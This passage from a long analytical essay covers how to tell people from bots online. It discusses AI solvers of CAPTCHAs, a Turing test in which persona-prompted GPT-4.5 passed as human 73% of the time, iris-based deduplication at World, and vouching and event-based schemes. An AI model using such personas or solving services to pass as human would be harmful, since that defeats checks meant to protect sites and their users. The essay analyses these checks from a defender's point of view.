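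The simulated operator could only alter images, whereas a real one can switch to a different kind of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) explains that switching used to be easy and effective because each solver could solve only one kind, but general-purpose models threaten this advantage. Salman and Bicakci report a 60.7% success rate for that paper's solver across 26 families of CAPTCHA, without training on any of them, though noise and advertising banners reduced it considerably.

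Programs can also solve puzzles that call for reasoning. These puzzles show a picture and ask about the objects in it, their attributes and their positions, such as which small cube stands to the left of the red ball (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026, *ViPer Strike*). In 2021 *Research on the Security of Visual Reasoning CAPTCHA* reported an 88.0% success rate against one such scheme. The solver in *ViPer Strike* stayed above 90% with several language models. Rewording the questions without changing the task lowered its success, which gives defenders some temporary protection.

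Programs still do badly on some other puzzles. Ousat and colleagues cite a benchmark in which seven models scored below 20% on six kinds of puzzle that involve precise pointing, ordering several objects or counting in a cluttered scene. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes 27 new formats aimed at weaknesses like these. Designers can still find tasks that people do better than programs, but they have to keep finding new ones.

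### Five minutes of conversation

The experiment behind the 73% figure that Porcelli cites tested whether AI models could pass as human in conversation, which might seem harder to fake than a few clicks. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI model at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

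Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Random guessing would have given 50%. LLaMa 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa 3.1 to 38%, not far above the 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with new judges and a fixed 15 minutes per game, the judges picked GPT-5, a newer model, 59% of the time.

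A short chat with an untrained judge no longer works for screening strangers. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of their games, so a website that admitted whichever party the judge chose would have turned away the real person that often. The result held in two quite different groups of judges, and neither age nor knowledge of AI consistently made judges more accurate.

Experts given an hour might be much better at telling the model from a human. The judges in this experiment had no training, no feedback and no reward for being right, and in 61% of games they made small talk. The few who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions did best. The model also had help from people, who chose its persona through a pilot study comparing several prompts and models, whereas the human witnesses had no coaching. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,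 Bergen comments that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so GPT-4.5 did differ from the humans in ways that judges noticed and misread. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one could therefore say GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a human. A website could not use this difference to detect bots for long, since an operator could presumably tone the persona down.

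The result also doesn't show that the model thinks, or that it met a standard set by Alan Turing. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted five minutes and 70% come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not his criterion. The paper also describes a larger experiment that is closer to a website's task of judging one visitor at a time. Over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They were right about their partner 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so four in ten bots passed as human.

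### The shrinking gap

These results fit a general argument about any test of behaviour. Suppose a test scores every visitor. People average 70 and bots average 40, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 50, the site refuses about 2% of people and admits 16% of bots. If the bots improve to an average of 60, the same threshold admits 84% of them. To get back to 16%, the site must raise the threshold to 70, which refuses half of all people.

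A better scoring method doesn't escape this if it uses the same observations. For each pattern that a site can observe in a visit, some share of people and some share of bots show it. D is the largest difference between these two shares for any pattern. Under any rule, the share of people the site admits can exceed the share of bots it admits by at most D. If D is 0.3 and the site must admit 98% of people, it will also admit at least 68% of bots. If D is zero, the test can't tell people from bots better than chance.

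The argument assumes that D shrinks, and so far it has, though unevenly. A bot can pass by imitating one pattern that is common among people, as GPT-4.5 did with a slangy persona, and doesn't need to reproduce the whole range of human behaviour. Once one program passes, anyone with a copy can run it ten thousand times. People are not getting better at test tasks such as picking out traffic lights, and a higher threshold first excludes those furthest from the average, including many disabled people.

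A defender can increase D again by observing something new, for example through a new puzzle format. The increase lasts until solvers adapt, which the 2026 results suggest takes months rather than years.

A better defence is to examine many visits together, because bots can be unusually alike as a group even when each one looks like an ordinary visitor. The health department noticed the suspicious vaping responses because they were so similar, although any one of them might have come from a hurried citizen. This method works against careless mass campaigns, but an operator can evade it by giving each bot a different persona. It also can't identify which visitors in a suspicious group are real, a problem the department faced when it discarded all 90,835 responses.

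### Making abuse expensive

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can accept all of this and reply that a test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A lock that a burglar can pick in ten minutes still prevents burglaries, and a bot check likewise works if getting past it costs more than the abuse earns.

We can check this reply against prices. The seven services in *Broken Gates* charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solved puzzles, or at most half a cent each. Even if a service charged $3 per thousand attempts and only 23% of them worked, each success would cost only 1.3 cents. That may be enough to ruin a spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per message, but it would not deter a ticket tout expecting a $50 profit. At the top price of $5.00 per thousand, the whole vaping campaign would have cost an extra $454.

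The test also takes up honest visitors' time. Searles and colleagues paid their participants about $8 an hour. At that rate, the 20 seconds a person spends on an image puzzle are worth 4.4 cents, roughly nine times what the most expensive solver charges. Making the puzzles longer may therefore raise costs more for a site's visitors than for its attackers.

Attackers do pay to have these tests solved. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that the solving market takes between $4.8 million and $128 million a year, a range too wide to show much more than that the market exists. They also cite an analysis by Kasada, a security company, of 22 groups that try out stolen passwords in bulk. Solving services and rented home internet connections were used in 65% of these groups' attacks, and 85% of the targeted organisations had bot detection. These figures don't show how well the checks deter attackers,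 because they leave out those who gave up because of the cost. The checks are probably a sound defence against cheap, low-value abuse.

An attacker pays for a puzzle at every attempt, but can reuse an established browser history to pass background scoring. Ousat and colleagues found that with such a history, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt. However, they made at most 100 attempts with each combination of agent and model, on pages they ran themselves. One account that logged in 90,000 times would probably attract attention, so an attacker at that scale would need many accounts, each with its own history.

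A site could build on this by limiting what each account may do, or by tying the test result to a particular device, as Ousat and colleagues recommend. That would make large campaigns more expensive. But the site would then be relying on accounts or devices being scarce instead of testing behaviour, and Google lets one person open several accounts.

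## Can biometrics ensure that each person enrols only once?

Some issuers try to stop people from enrolling more than once by checking their bodies. At enrolment, they measure a feature that differs between people, such as the iris (the coloured ring around the pupil), and reject anyone whose measurements they already hold. The best-known of these issuers is World, formerly Worldcoin, which was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It photographs people's irises with a football-sized device called the Orb.

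### Comparing one person with everyone

Unlocking a phone by face takes one comparison, between the face at the camera and the owner's stored face. Engineers call this one-to-one verification. Deduplication compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Daugman recounts in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that India had to do this for some 1.4 billion people when it issued Aadhaar numbers, because people could gain extra subsidies by enrolling twice. If an issuer has 18 million holders, each new application takes 18 million comparisons, and any of them can go wrong.

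The same mistake also has opposite effects in the two settings.

| | One-to-one verification | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| False match (two people look like one) | Lets in an impostor | Refuses an innocent newcomer |
| Missed match (one person looks like two) | Locks out the owner | Enrols someone twice |

World uses both kinds of comparison. It uses one-to-one verification for a badge that users can show on Zoom calls, checking them through their phone camera against their own Orb record (Nusca, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, 2026). World's credential for a unique person still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). People who haven't visited one can still get a separate "Proof of Presence" from a quick phone check, or use government credentials to prove details such as their age or nationality.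 Requiring the Orb for uniqueness is sensible, because a comparison with one stored record can support a claim of presence but can't show that the person has no second record.

### From an eye to a code

To compare irises quickly, software turns each one into a string of bits. It finds the iris in the photograph, unrolls the ring into a rectangle and applies small wave-shaped patterns, called Gabor filters, at many points. At each point it measures the phase of the response, which is roughly how far the light and dark texture is shifted relative to the wave. It stores only which quarter of the cycle the phase falls in, which takes two bits.

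According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, an unofficial copy of an older World whitepaper, the software ignores the strength of the response because lighting, contrast and camera settings change the strength a good deal but hardly affect the phase. In one demonstration, noise that made the iris texture unrecognisable changed fewer than 20% of the bits.

Eyelids and lashes cover part of most irises, so each code comes with a mask that marks the unusable bits. To compare two codes, the software calculates the fraction of bits that disagree among the positions usable in both, known as the Hamming distance. If 10,000 positions are usable and 2,500 disagree, the distance is 0.25. Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye disagree on far fewer, and the issuer declares a match when the distance is below a threshold, such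 as 0.30.

The threshold can be this lenient because an iris contains so much randomness. Daugman's codes have 2,048 bits, but neighbouring bits tend to agree, so each code has only about 245 bits of entropy. Comparing codes from two different eyes is therefore like tossing a fair coin 245 times and counting each head as a mismatch. The chance of getting fewer than 30% heads is below one in a billion, so the software can match two photographs of the same eye even if nearly 30% of their bits differ, with little risk of confusing two people.

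### The birthday problem

Only 23 people need to be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Daugman applies the same reasoning to biometrics. Suppose a comparison of two different people produces a false match with probability *f*, the false match rate. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that no pair produces a false match is

(1 − *f*)^(N(N − 1)/2).

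A false match becomes likelier than not when this falls below one half. Taking logarithms gives N(N − 1)/2 × ln(1 − *f*) = −0.693. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is very nearly −*f*, and for large N, N(N − 1) is very nearly N². The result is

N ≈ √(1.386 / *f*).

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a good benchmark for face recognition, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to include two people the system mistakes for each other. At 1 in 10¹², the group would need about 1.2 million people. Enrolling ten times as many people at the same risk requires a false match rate a hundred times lower.

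Iris codes can reach very low rates because each small tightening of the threshold has a large effect. Daugman compares his predictions with measurements by NIST, the US standards institute:

| Share of bits allowed to disagree | Predicted false match rate | Rate measured by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 33% | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
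| 28% | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

In its largest test, NIST compared each of 315,000 iris images with 3.9 million others, for a total of 1.2 trillion comparisons. The two sets came from populations that lived far apart and had different occupations, so NIST could treat every match as false. It could not have done this within a single collection, because someone might be enrolled twice under different names, and researchers would then count the software's correct match as an error. Earlier databases contained such people, including paid student volunteers who had changed their names to enrol again.

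Prediction and measurement agree well over a range of more than a millionfold, but less well at the end that matters most for large populations. At 28%, the measured rate was more than twice the predicted rate, and it was based on only about 30 false matches in the whole test. A rate of 1 in 10¹² would have produced about one false match.

Daugman's argument for enrolling all of humanity relies on much lower false match rates. At a threshold of 0.29, a single eye produces a false match about once in 10¹⁰ comparisons. A person's left and right irises are almost completely independent, so requiring both to match lowers the rate to about 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, the formula gives roughly 12 billion people. Nobody can measure a rate that low directly, and it depends on the two eyes being independent in practice as well as in anatomy. Someone who squints at the camera hides part of both irises, which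 leaves fewer bits to compare in each eye and makes a chance match more likely in both at once. The true rate could be far higher and still be good enough, though, as the effect on newcomers shows.

### What a false match does to a newcomer

The birthday calculation concerns the first false match anywhere in the population, which is a stricter standard than an issuer needs. At a false match rate (*f*) of 1 in 10¹², the "limit" of 1.2 million people means that the issuer has probably refused one innocent person out of 1.2 million. Applicants care more about their own chance of wrongful refusal. A newcomer who faces N comparisons passes them all with probability (1 − *f*)^N, so the chance of refusal is about 1 − e^(−N*f*).

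With 18 million people enrolled, a false match rate of 10⁻⁸ gives N*f* = 0.18 and wrongly flags about 16% of newcomers as duplicates. A rate of 10⁻¹² flags about 1 in 55,000. A rate of 10⁻⁸ would be excellent for one-to-one verification, since an impostor would need around a hundred million tries, but it is hardly usable for deduplication at this scale.

At 10⁻⁸, a flag is also weak evidence that someone has enrolled before. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 applicants have enrolled before and that the system catches all of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,630 of the other 9,900, so 94% of the people it flags have not enrolled before. At 10⁻¹², nearly everyone it flags has.

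An applicant's risk of being wrongly refused grows with the number of people already enrolled. Enrolling N people produces about N²*f*/2 wrongful refusals, where *f* is the false match rate per comparison. At a rate of 10⁻¹², enrolling a billion people wrongly refuses about 500,000, or one in 2,000. The expected number of wrongful refusals among the first million applicants is about 0.5, while the last applicants each face a risk of one in 1,000. Early results from a small biometric system are therefore a poor guide to how often it will wrongly refuse later applicants.

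The chance of a missed match doesn't grow this way. WorldDAO points out that only the record from a repeat applicant's own earlier enrolment can expose them. Someone who tries to enrol again has the same chance of success whether the issuer has a thousand holders or a billion.

### One eye or both

An issuer that scans both eyes can refuse an applicant if either eye matches an enrolled person's, or only if both do. The either-eye rule catches more repeat applicants, because the system would have to miss the match on both eyes to let one through. But it also wrongly refuses more first-time applicants, because a chance match on one eye is enough.

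WorldDAO's document compares the two rules for several sets of error rates, two of which come from published work. One is an older figure of Daugman's, with a false match rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per eye and 0.014% of true matches missed. The other, for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, is 10⁻⁸ with 4.5% missed. If errors in the two eyes are independent, these rates have the following consequences with 18 million people enrolled:

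| | Either eye: newcomers refused | Either eye: repeats missed | Both eyes: newcomers refused | Both eyes: repeats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman's rates | 98% | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC's rates | 30% | 0.2% | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |

The whitepaper concluded that the either-eye rule breaks down at a few million users and that an issuer needs the both-eyes rule to enrol billions. At the time, it put the error rates of World's own algorithm close to Daugman's. The both-eyes rule, however, misses more repeat enrolments. With NEC's rates, about one in eleven people who came back for a second credential would get one, as the last column shows.

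It isn't clear that World followed this advice. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers who worked on World's matching system, describes the check on the second eye as added protection against missed matches, which fits the either-eye rule. If World uses this rule, it needs a false match rate below about 1 in 3.6 billion per eye to refuse fewer than 1% of newcomers with 18 million people enrolled. That is about 400 times lower than the older Daugman rate that the whitepaper used as a benchmark for World's algorithm. By Daugman's predictions, a threshold of 0.29 would achieve this, so the rule is workable at World's present size, but World would need to tighten the threshold as enrolment grows.

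### Some irises have less to measure

Iris texture varies between ethnic groups. In people of Sub-Saharan African descent, a thick layer of pigment cells at the front of the iris produces coarser features than the fine fibres typical of people from further north. Daugman estimates the entropy of a group's irises by comparing the codes of many pairs of different eyes. He treats each comparison as if it were a series of coin tosses and calculates the number of tosses from the spread of the distances between codes. In a West African database with 1.36 million pairings, the standard deviation was 0.0331, which gives 0.25 / 0.0331², or about 228 bits. Estimates for the groups studied range from about 225 to 265 bits.

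This small difference has a large effect on false matches. Daugman calculates that, using one eye per person and a threshold of 0.28, a population with 225 bits can reach 134,000 people before a false match becomes likely, while one with 265 bits can reach 1.02 million. By the birthday formula, the false match rate is inversely proportional to the square of this population size, so it is (1,020,000 / 134,000)², or about 58, times higher at 225 bits. The rates are roughly 1 in 13 billion at 225 bits and 1 in 750 billion at 265 bits.

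If 18 million people from one such group had enrolled, a newcomer from that group would have about a 1 in 720 chance of being wrongly refused in the low-entropy case and about a 1 in 42,000 chance in the high-entropy case. Real databases contain a mix of groups, and Daugman's table doesn't cover comparisons between groups, so the actual gap in risk for any issuer would depend on who had enrolled.

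The remedy is to lower the threshold. At 0.24, the low-entropy capacity rises to 16 million people and the high-entropy capacity to 278 million. The ratio between the two false match rates widens to about 300, but the higher rate is now so low that the newcomer's risk, again with 18 million enrolled, falls to about 1 in 10 million. Missed matches increase only slightly. Daugman cites NIST results in which making the false match rate 10,000 to 100,000 times lower less than doubled them. An issuer can therefore protect every group by setting the threshold for the group with the least entropy. An issuer that tunes its system to the average, or tests it mostly on Europeans, may not notice that it is refusing some groups far more often than others.

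### Inside World's system

Enrolment at World starts with an Orb, which photographs both eyes and checks that they belong to a live person. The liveness check is needed because a fake iris unlike any on record would pass deduplication. According to WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, from the same unofficial copy of the whitepaper, wrongful admissions depend largely on how well the system detects attempts to fool the scanner. Of the five claims, humanness depends on the liveness check and uniqueness on deduplication, and neither check can make up for a failure of the other.

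The Orb then computes the iris codes and masks. Each code has 12,800 bits. Because people tilt their heads, the system compares each eye's code in 31 slightly rotated versions.

The codes can't stay on the Orb, because the system must compare them with everyone else's. World's developer, Tools for Humanity, originally ran this comparison on a server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. That gave one company a database of codes derived from its users' bodies. In 2024 World moved the codes to a system that splits them among several parties, and it deleted the old system, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*.

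The splitting is called secret sharing. The secret number can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The Orb's software picks a random line through that height and gives each of three parties a different point on it. A single party learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point could cross the axis at any height, but two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret.

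The parties can calculate with their points without pooling them. If each adds its points for two secrets, the results lie on a new line that crosses the axis at the sum of the secrets. Multiplication also requires the parties to exchange some randomised messages. Bloemen and colleagues use these two operations to compare iris codes. They write each position as +1 or −1 according to its bit, or as 0 if the mask hides it, then multiply two codes position by position and add up the products. Every agreement contributes +1 and every disagreement −1. If 10,000 positions are usable and the total is 5,000, then 7,500 agree and 2,500 disagree, so the distance is 0.25.

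The parties compare each distance with the threshold while the distances are still split into shares. They then combine the results into a single output that reveals whether the newcomer matched anybody, but not whom. If there is no match, they store the shares of the new codes and the person can receive a credential.

The work is fast enough for World's current size. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) quotes a capacity of up to 50 million comparisons between people per second. At that rate, searching 18 million records takes about a third of a second. Bloemen and colleagues had reached 4.29 billion comparisons per second in their tests. The two figures are probably consistent, because comparing two people takes 62 code comparisons, one for each combination of eye and rotation.

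The privacy of the codes depends on who the parties are. The protocol assumes that most of them are honest, so that with three parties no two collude, and that all of them follow the instructions. By 2025 the outside institutions involved were the software company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the South Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation ran any of the computers, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Separate institutions in different countries are less likely to collude than departments of one company. Secret sharing protects the codes from being read, but it doesn't make the matching more accurate, and under this protocol a party that departed from the instructions could corrupt the result.

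Eightco (2026) reports that the Orb had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026, and that 39 million had joined World's network in some form. Eightco is an investment company that holds about 8% of the circulating supply of World's cryptocurrency, so it has a financial interest in high figures. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists Spain, Brazil, Kenya and several other places where World is banned or faces regulatory enforcement.

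### Correct verdicts, duplicate credentials

*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how an issuer can give one person more than one credential even if its matching algorithm is perfect. Suppose a woman opens two enrolment sessions at the same moment, and each searches a copy of the records as they stood when the session began. She is in neither copy, so both searches correctly find no match. Each session then adds her to the records and issues her a credential.

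Other failures occur between searching the records and storing the new one. If the system stores a different code from the one it searched for, the new record may be useless, in which case the next search won't find the person. The next search will also miss the person if the computer that keeps the records drops the new entry but reports success. A "unique" verdict applies only to the code and the copy of the records used in the search, but the issuer needs one that holds for the person and for the records at the time it grants the credential.

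BioBind closes these gaps by tying the steps together. A certified enrolment station derives everything from one capture and signs it, a committee confirms that the new record has been added, and the system cancels any session if somebody else has enrolled since it began. On the woman's second attempt, the search finds the record from her first. The system also cancels the sessions of strangers who happen to enrol at the same time, though they can try again. This may be a nuisance in a busy system such as World's, whose engineers were designing for ten applicants per second. At that rate, most sessions could overlap with somebody else's.

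Wang and colleagues demonstrated the failures on a simplified model of a different research system and did not audit World's live service. Any such issuer has to prevent these failures, but they are not known flaws in World's service.

BioBind can't correct for a matcher that fails to recognise someone, and the paper measures how often this happens with faces. The researchers enrolled a neutral photograph of each of 98 volunteers from a research database, then submitted the volunteers' other photographs as attempts to enrol again. In these pictures people covered part of their face, wore glasses, pulled expressions or turned by up to 30 degrees. The system missed 1.8% of 3,273 attempts when the threshold was set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 4.6% when it was set for 1 in 100,000. It caught every attempt that used another neutral photograph.

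These volunteers were cooperative and followed set poses, so a determined cheat who could choose the best disguise might do better. Repeated attempts also help, since ten attempts with a 1.8% chance each have a combined chance of up to 18%. An issuer therefore has to limit attempts, but it can't count attempts per person until it can tell people apart. Wang and colleagues suggest supervised enrolment, where staff would notice someone who kept coming back.

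The 1.8% also comes from a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which no large issuer could use. At that rate, a newcomer to a database of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of being wrongly refused. In a second experiment, with uncontrolled photographs of celebrities, Wang and colleagues estimated that keeping wrongful refusals acceptable in a database of a million people would mean missing more than 60% of repeat enrolments. They used a single face-recognition model from 2018, and newer models with better photographs would surely improve on this. But faces have less randomness than irises, and about 1% of people have an identical twin, whose face the software cannot distinguish from theirs. Daugman reports that the iris codes of identical twins differ as much as those of strangers.

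### Outside tests

The independent security firm Least Authority audited part of World's system, the protocol for matching secret-shared codes, twice, in April and November 2024. Its *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report* covers the first version, and its *World* (2024) covers the second, which used three computers instead of two and a different way of sharing the codes. Such audits check whether the protocol and its code work as intended. They don't measure how often the Orb mistakes one person for another or accepts a fake eye.

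NIST tests iris-matching algorithms on images from real deployments, none of which used the Orb. In results that NIST (2026) updated in May, one algorithm searched a database of 500,000 people. Using both eyes, it missed 0.5% of repeat enrolments when set to wrongly flag 1% of newcomers, and 0.6% when set to wrongly flag 0.1%. With one eye, the stricter setting raised missed matches from 1.2% to 11.3%, which is a strong argument for scanning both. World's database is 36 times larger, at 18 million people. If comparisons are independent, the setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of newcomers at 500,000 people would flag about 3.5% at 18 million, so an issuer of that size would need an even stricter setting.

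Neither Least Authority's audits nor NIST's trial tested people at an Orb. A fairly small test at an Orb could measure two of the three errors. If outside examiners asked enrolled volunteers to try enrolling again, in any disguise they liked, and the system caught all 3,000 attempts, the true miss rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%. Examiners could test fake eyes in the same way, but only the kinds they thought of.

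The false match rate is too low to measure with volunteers, but World already has enough data to measure it. Comparing a million people who enrolled in Argentina with a million who enrolled in Japan would take 10¹² comparisons, about as many as NIST made. Anyone who enrolled in both countries would look like a false match. Examiners could avoid most of these cases by comparing only people who enrolled within a few hours of each other, since nobody can travel between the two countries that quickly.

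## Can uniqueness be established without biometrics?

An issuer can also do without biometrics by handing out credentials everywhere at the same moment, so that each person can collect only one because nobody can be in two places at once. Other issuers establish uniqueness through acquaintances who vouch for a person, a state's register, or accounts that take money or effort to open. These methods differ most in how hard it is for someone who already has one identity to get a second.

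### One body in one place

A pseudonym party gives each person one token, but someone could collect one in Lyon and another in Geneva later that day. Parties that recognise each other's tokens must therefore close their doors at the same instant. In a worldwide network, noon for one party would be 3 a.m. for another. Ford suggests either varying the hour from one event to the next or dividing the world into about three federations of eight time zones each. A few people near the edge of a federation could then attend two parties, but tokens last only until the next event, so they would have to repeat the trip each time to keep a second token.

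Dishonest organisers are a greater danger than travellers, since they could add false entries to the list or use AI to fake footage of a crowd. Ford proposes a secret lottery that sends volunteers from one location to the party at another. The volunteers reveal themselves only afterwards, with their own recordings. If organisers reported 500 attendees at an empty hall, a single volunteer would expose them.

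Few people have tried this. 33C3 Public Wiki's *PoParty* (2016) announced a one-hour party for 29 December 2016 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' convention in Hamburg. In a mailing-list thread, Nordberg's *PoP-parties* (2017), a colleague of the organiser, Philipp Jovanovic, recalled that around 30 people took part and used their tokens to vote on the convention's talks. The same group, from the Swiss university EPFL, held another party in Lausanne in 2017. In *Proof of Personhood tokens on the Ethereum blockchain*, Roussel (2017) describes how each attendee deposited a cryptographic key and the organisers marked her with a permanent marker so that she couldn't deposit another. Roussel thought that large or multiple parties would require people either to trust the members or to accept a more complicated system. *Proof of Personhood*, by EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT),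 now lists the center's support for the project as inactive.

Merino and Ford (2025) point out in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* that people already attend concerts, protests and religious services, usually without pay. Handing out tokens at such events looks practical. At five seconds per scan, 20 exit lines could let 10,000 people out in about 42 minutes. But people go to concerts for the music, and concerts in different cities aren't synchronized, so one person might be able to collect tokens at more than one.

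*Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) objects on legal grounds that pseudonym parties need freedom of assembly, freedom of association and the right to wear a mask, all of which many countries restrict. The mask point is the weakest, because people who don't mind being recognised can attend without one. But a government that can refuse permits for gatherings could certainly stop the parties.

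Paying people to attend may work better than relying on their interest. Encointer, a Swiss project, pays an income in local currencies to people who attend its ceremonies. Software randomly assigns participants to small groups, which all meet at the same time in different places. Each group's members confirm who is there, and everyone they confirm gets paid. Attending once doesn't show that a person always uses the same identity, so an identity becomes more credible with each ceremony its holder attends.

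The protocol's designer, Alain Brenzikofer, assumes that honest people are the majority of established participants at every meeting (in a paper republished as *How Local Digital Currencies Are Created and Governed by Their Communities*, escholar, 2025). A dishonest majority could confirm people who never came. Brenzikofer doesn't formally prove that an honest majority is enough, and the assumption is more likely to fail in small groups. If a fifth of established participants are dishonest and groups form at random, the dishonest have a majority in about 10% of groups of three, the minimum size, but in only about 1% of groups of eleven.

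Encointer remains small. Its report on the first half of 2025 counted just over 110 established members in Dar es Salaam, its largest community. More than 20 people had attended a gathering in Zaria, Nigeria, and the original Zurich community was dormant with seven members. The project spent 84,500 Swiss francs in those six months, or about 600 francs per member. Most of that went on software, staff work and infrastructure, so the cost per person would fall if membership grew. Critics in a forum thread, *Encointer Treasury Proposal*, complained that the project still had very few users after five years of funding. The team replied that its blockchain was as active as another well-known one had been, but that doesn't show how many people use it.

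A second identity is expensive under this method because a second person has to attend. To get 90,835 tokens, the number of responses flagged in the vaping consultation, a campaign would have to bring 90,835 people to parties at the same hour. At a hypothetical £10 each, that would cost over £900,000, compared with about £9,000 for the same number of 10p phone numbers. The campaign would have to pay again once the tokens expired, and the operation would be hard to keep secret. A campaign could still pay stand-ins, but Brenzikofer leaves them out of his threat model because they don't increase the amount of currency issued. That is a fair argument if the tokens are used to distribute an income, but not if they are used for voting. Stand-ins are much cheaper when the event is held online. Merino and Ford report that pools of paid people came to dominate Idena, a network where participants solve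 puzzles during the same two minutes.

### Friends who vouch

Vouching doesn't require people to take part at a set time. In 2006, Haifeng Yu and colleagues published SybilGuard, a protocol for networks in which each link joins two people who trust each other. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another freely, but must persuade a real person to link to a fake account. SybilGuard therefore assumes that the fake accounts form a cluster with few links to everyone else.

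To use this, each member's software randomly and permanently pairs every incoming link with an outgoing link, so a route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same one. To check a newcomer, a member follows one route from itself and one from the newcomer, and accepts the newcomer if the routes cross. In a network of a million members, two honest routes of a few thousand steps will probably cross, for much the same reason as in the birthday problem. Routes can leave the fake cluster only through its few links to real people, and all routes that leave through the same link follow the same path from there. Each member on that path registers only as many newcomers as a route has steps, so one link can admit a few thousand fakes rather than an unlimited number.

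That limit is useful only if links to real people are hard to get. On social networks, many users accept requests from strangers because they want followers. An attacker can also avoid building a cluster by giving each fake account its own real friends. Someone who wants only one extra identity can do this without deceiving those friends about who she is. A woman could register once with her colleagues and once, under another name, with her choir. She would appear in the system as two ordinary people with separate circles.

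A person's friends can confirm that she exists because they have met her, but however careful they are, they can't confirm that she has no other account, because they have nothing to observe. Ford adds that people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and that asking friends to certify that someone has no second persona would encourage them to watch one another.

BrightID, which builds its network at online verification parties, has this weakness. Its software applies SybilRank, a relative of SybilGuard, to the connections people make there. Someone could attend parties in consecutive weeks under different names, so a second identity takes an evening or two of conversation. Passport's *What Is Proof of Personhood?* adds that BrightID is vulnerable to groups that collude and that newcomers need existing connections. Passport makes a competing system, Human Passport, but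 both criticisms follow from BrightID's method.

Duniter, a currency project that began in France, requires each member to be certified by several others, and the certifications expire. This makes a second identity harder to get and keep but doesn't prevent one, since the same person can renew both. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) reports rough community estimates that Duniter's basic income came to about $30 a month, which might tempt many ordinary members, not just a single large attacker, to seek a second income.

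The Proof of Humanity registry, which runs on Ethereum, adds a video and a financial penalty. As *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes it, an applicant uploads a video of herself and someone already in the registry vouches for her. For a set period, others can challenge her for not being human or for already having an account. She also puts down a deposit, which she gets back if she is accepted. If jurors on Kleros, an online arbitration service, rule against her, the deposit goes to the challenger.

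The deposit deters cheats only if challengers catch enough of them. Suppose the deposit is $100 and challengers catch half of all fake applications. Faking then pays off on average only if an accepted fake is worth more than $100. If they catch one in ten, it only has to be worth more than about $11. Raising the deposit restores the deterrent but keeps out people who can't spare the money, even for a few weeks.

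This registry still relies on biometrics, because a challenger who suspects a duplicate has to compare faces. Volunteers or their software do the deduplication that the issuer did in the previous method. Everyone must be able to see the videos for this to work, so applicants give up more privacy than they would to an issuer that keeps its scans secret. A convincing AI-generated video of a nonexistent person would match no earlier face, so only an honest person refusing to vouch for it could stop it.

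### The state's register

SybilGuard acknowledges that a central authority could easily control Sybil attacks by issuing one credential per person, for instance by checking government-issued numbers. Porcelli recounts its objections that users worldwide were unlikely to all trust one authority and that demands for sensitive information would probably scare people away. Porcelli replies that European states already hold this information and have to keep their records unique.

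Under a 2024 regulation, every EU member state must offer its residents at least one free digital identity wallet. The wallet holds person identification data, or PID, a signed set of details that must be unique to its holder within that state. Porcelli cites a European Commission discussion paper for the claim that proof of possessing a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, provided a rate limit prevents re-use. The wallets are due by December 2026. As of 31 October, Porcelli still listed them as due, and the rules for registering services that query them apply only from 24 December.

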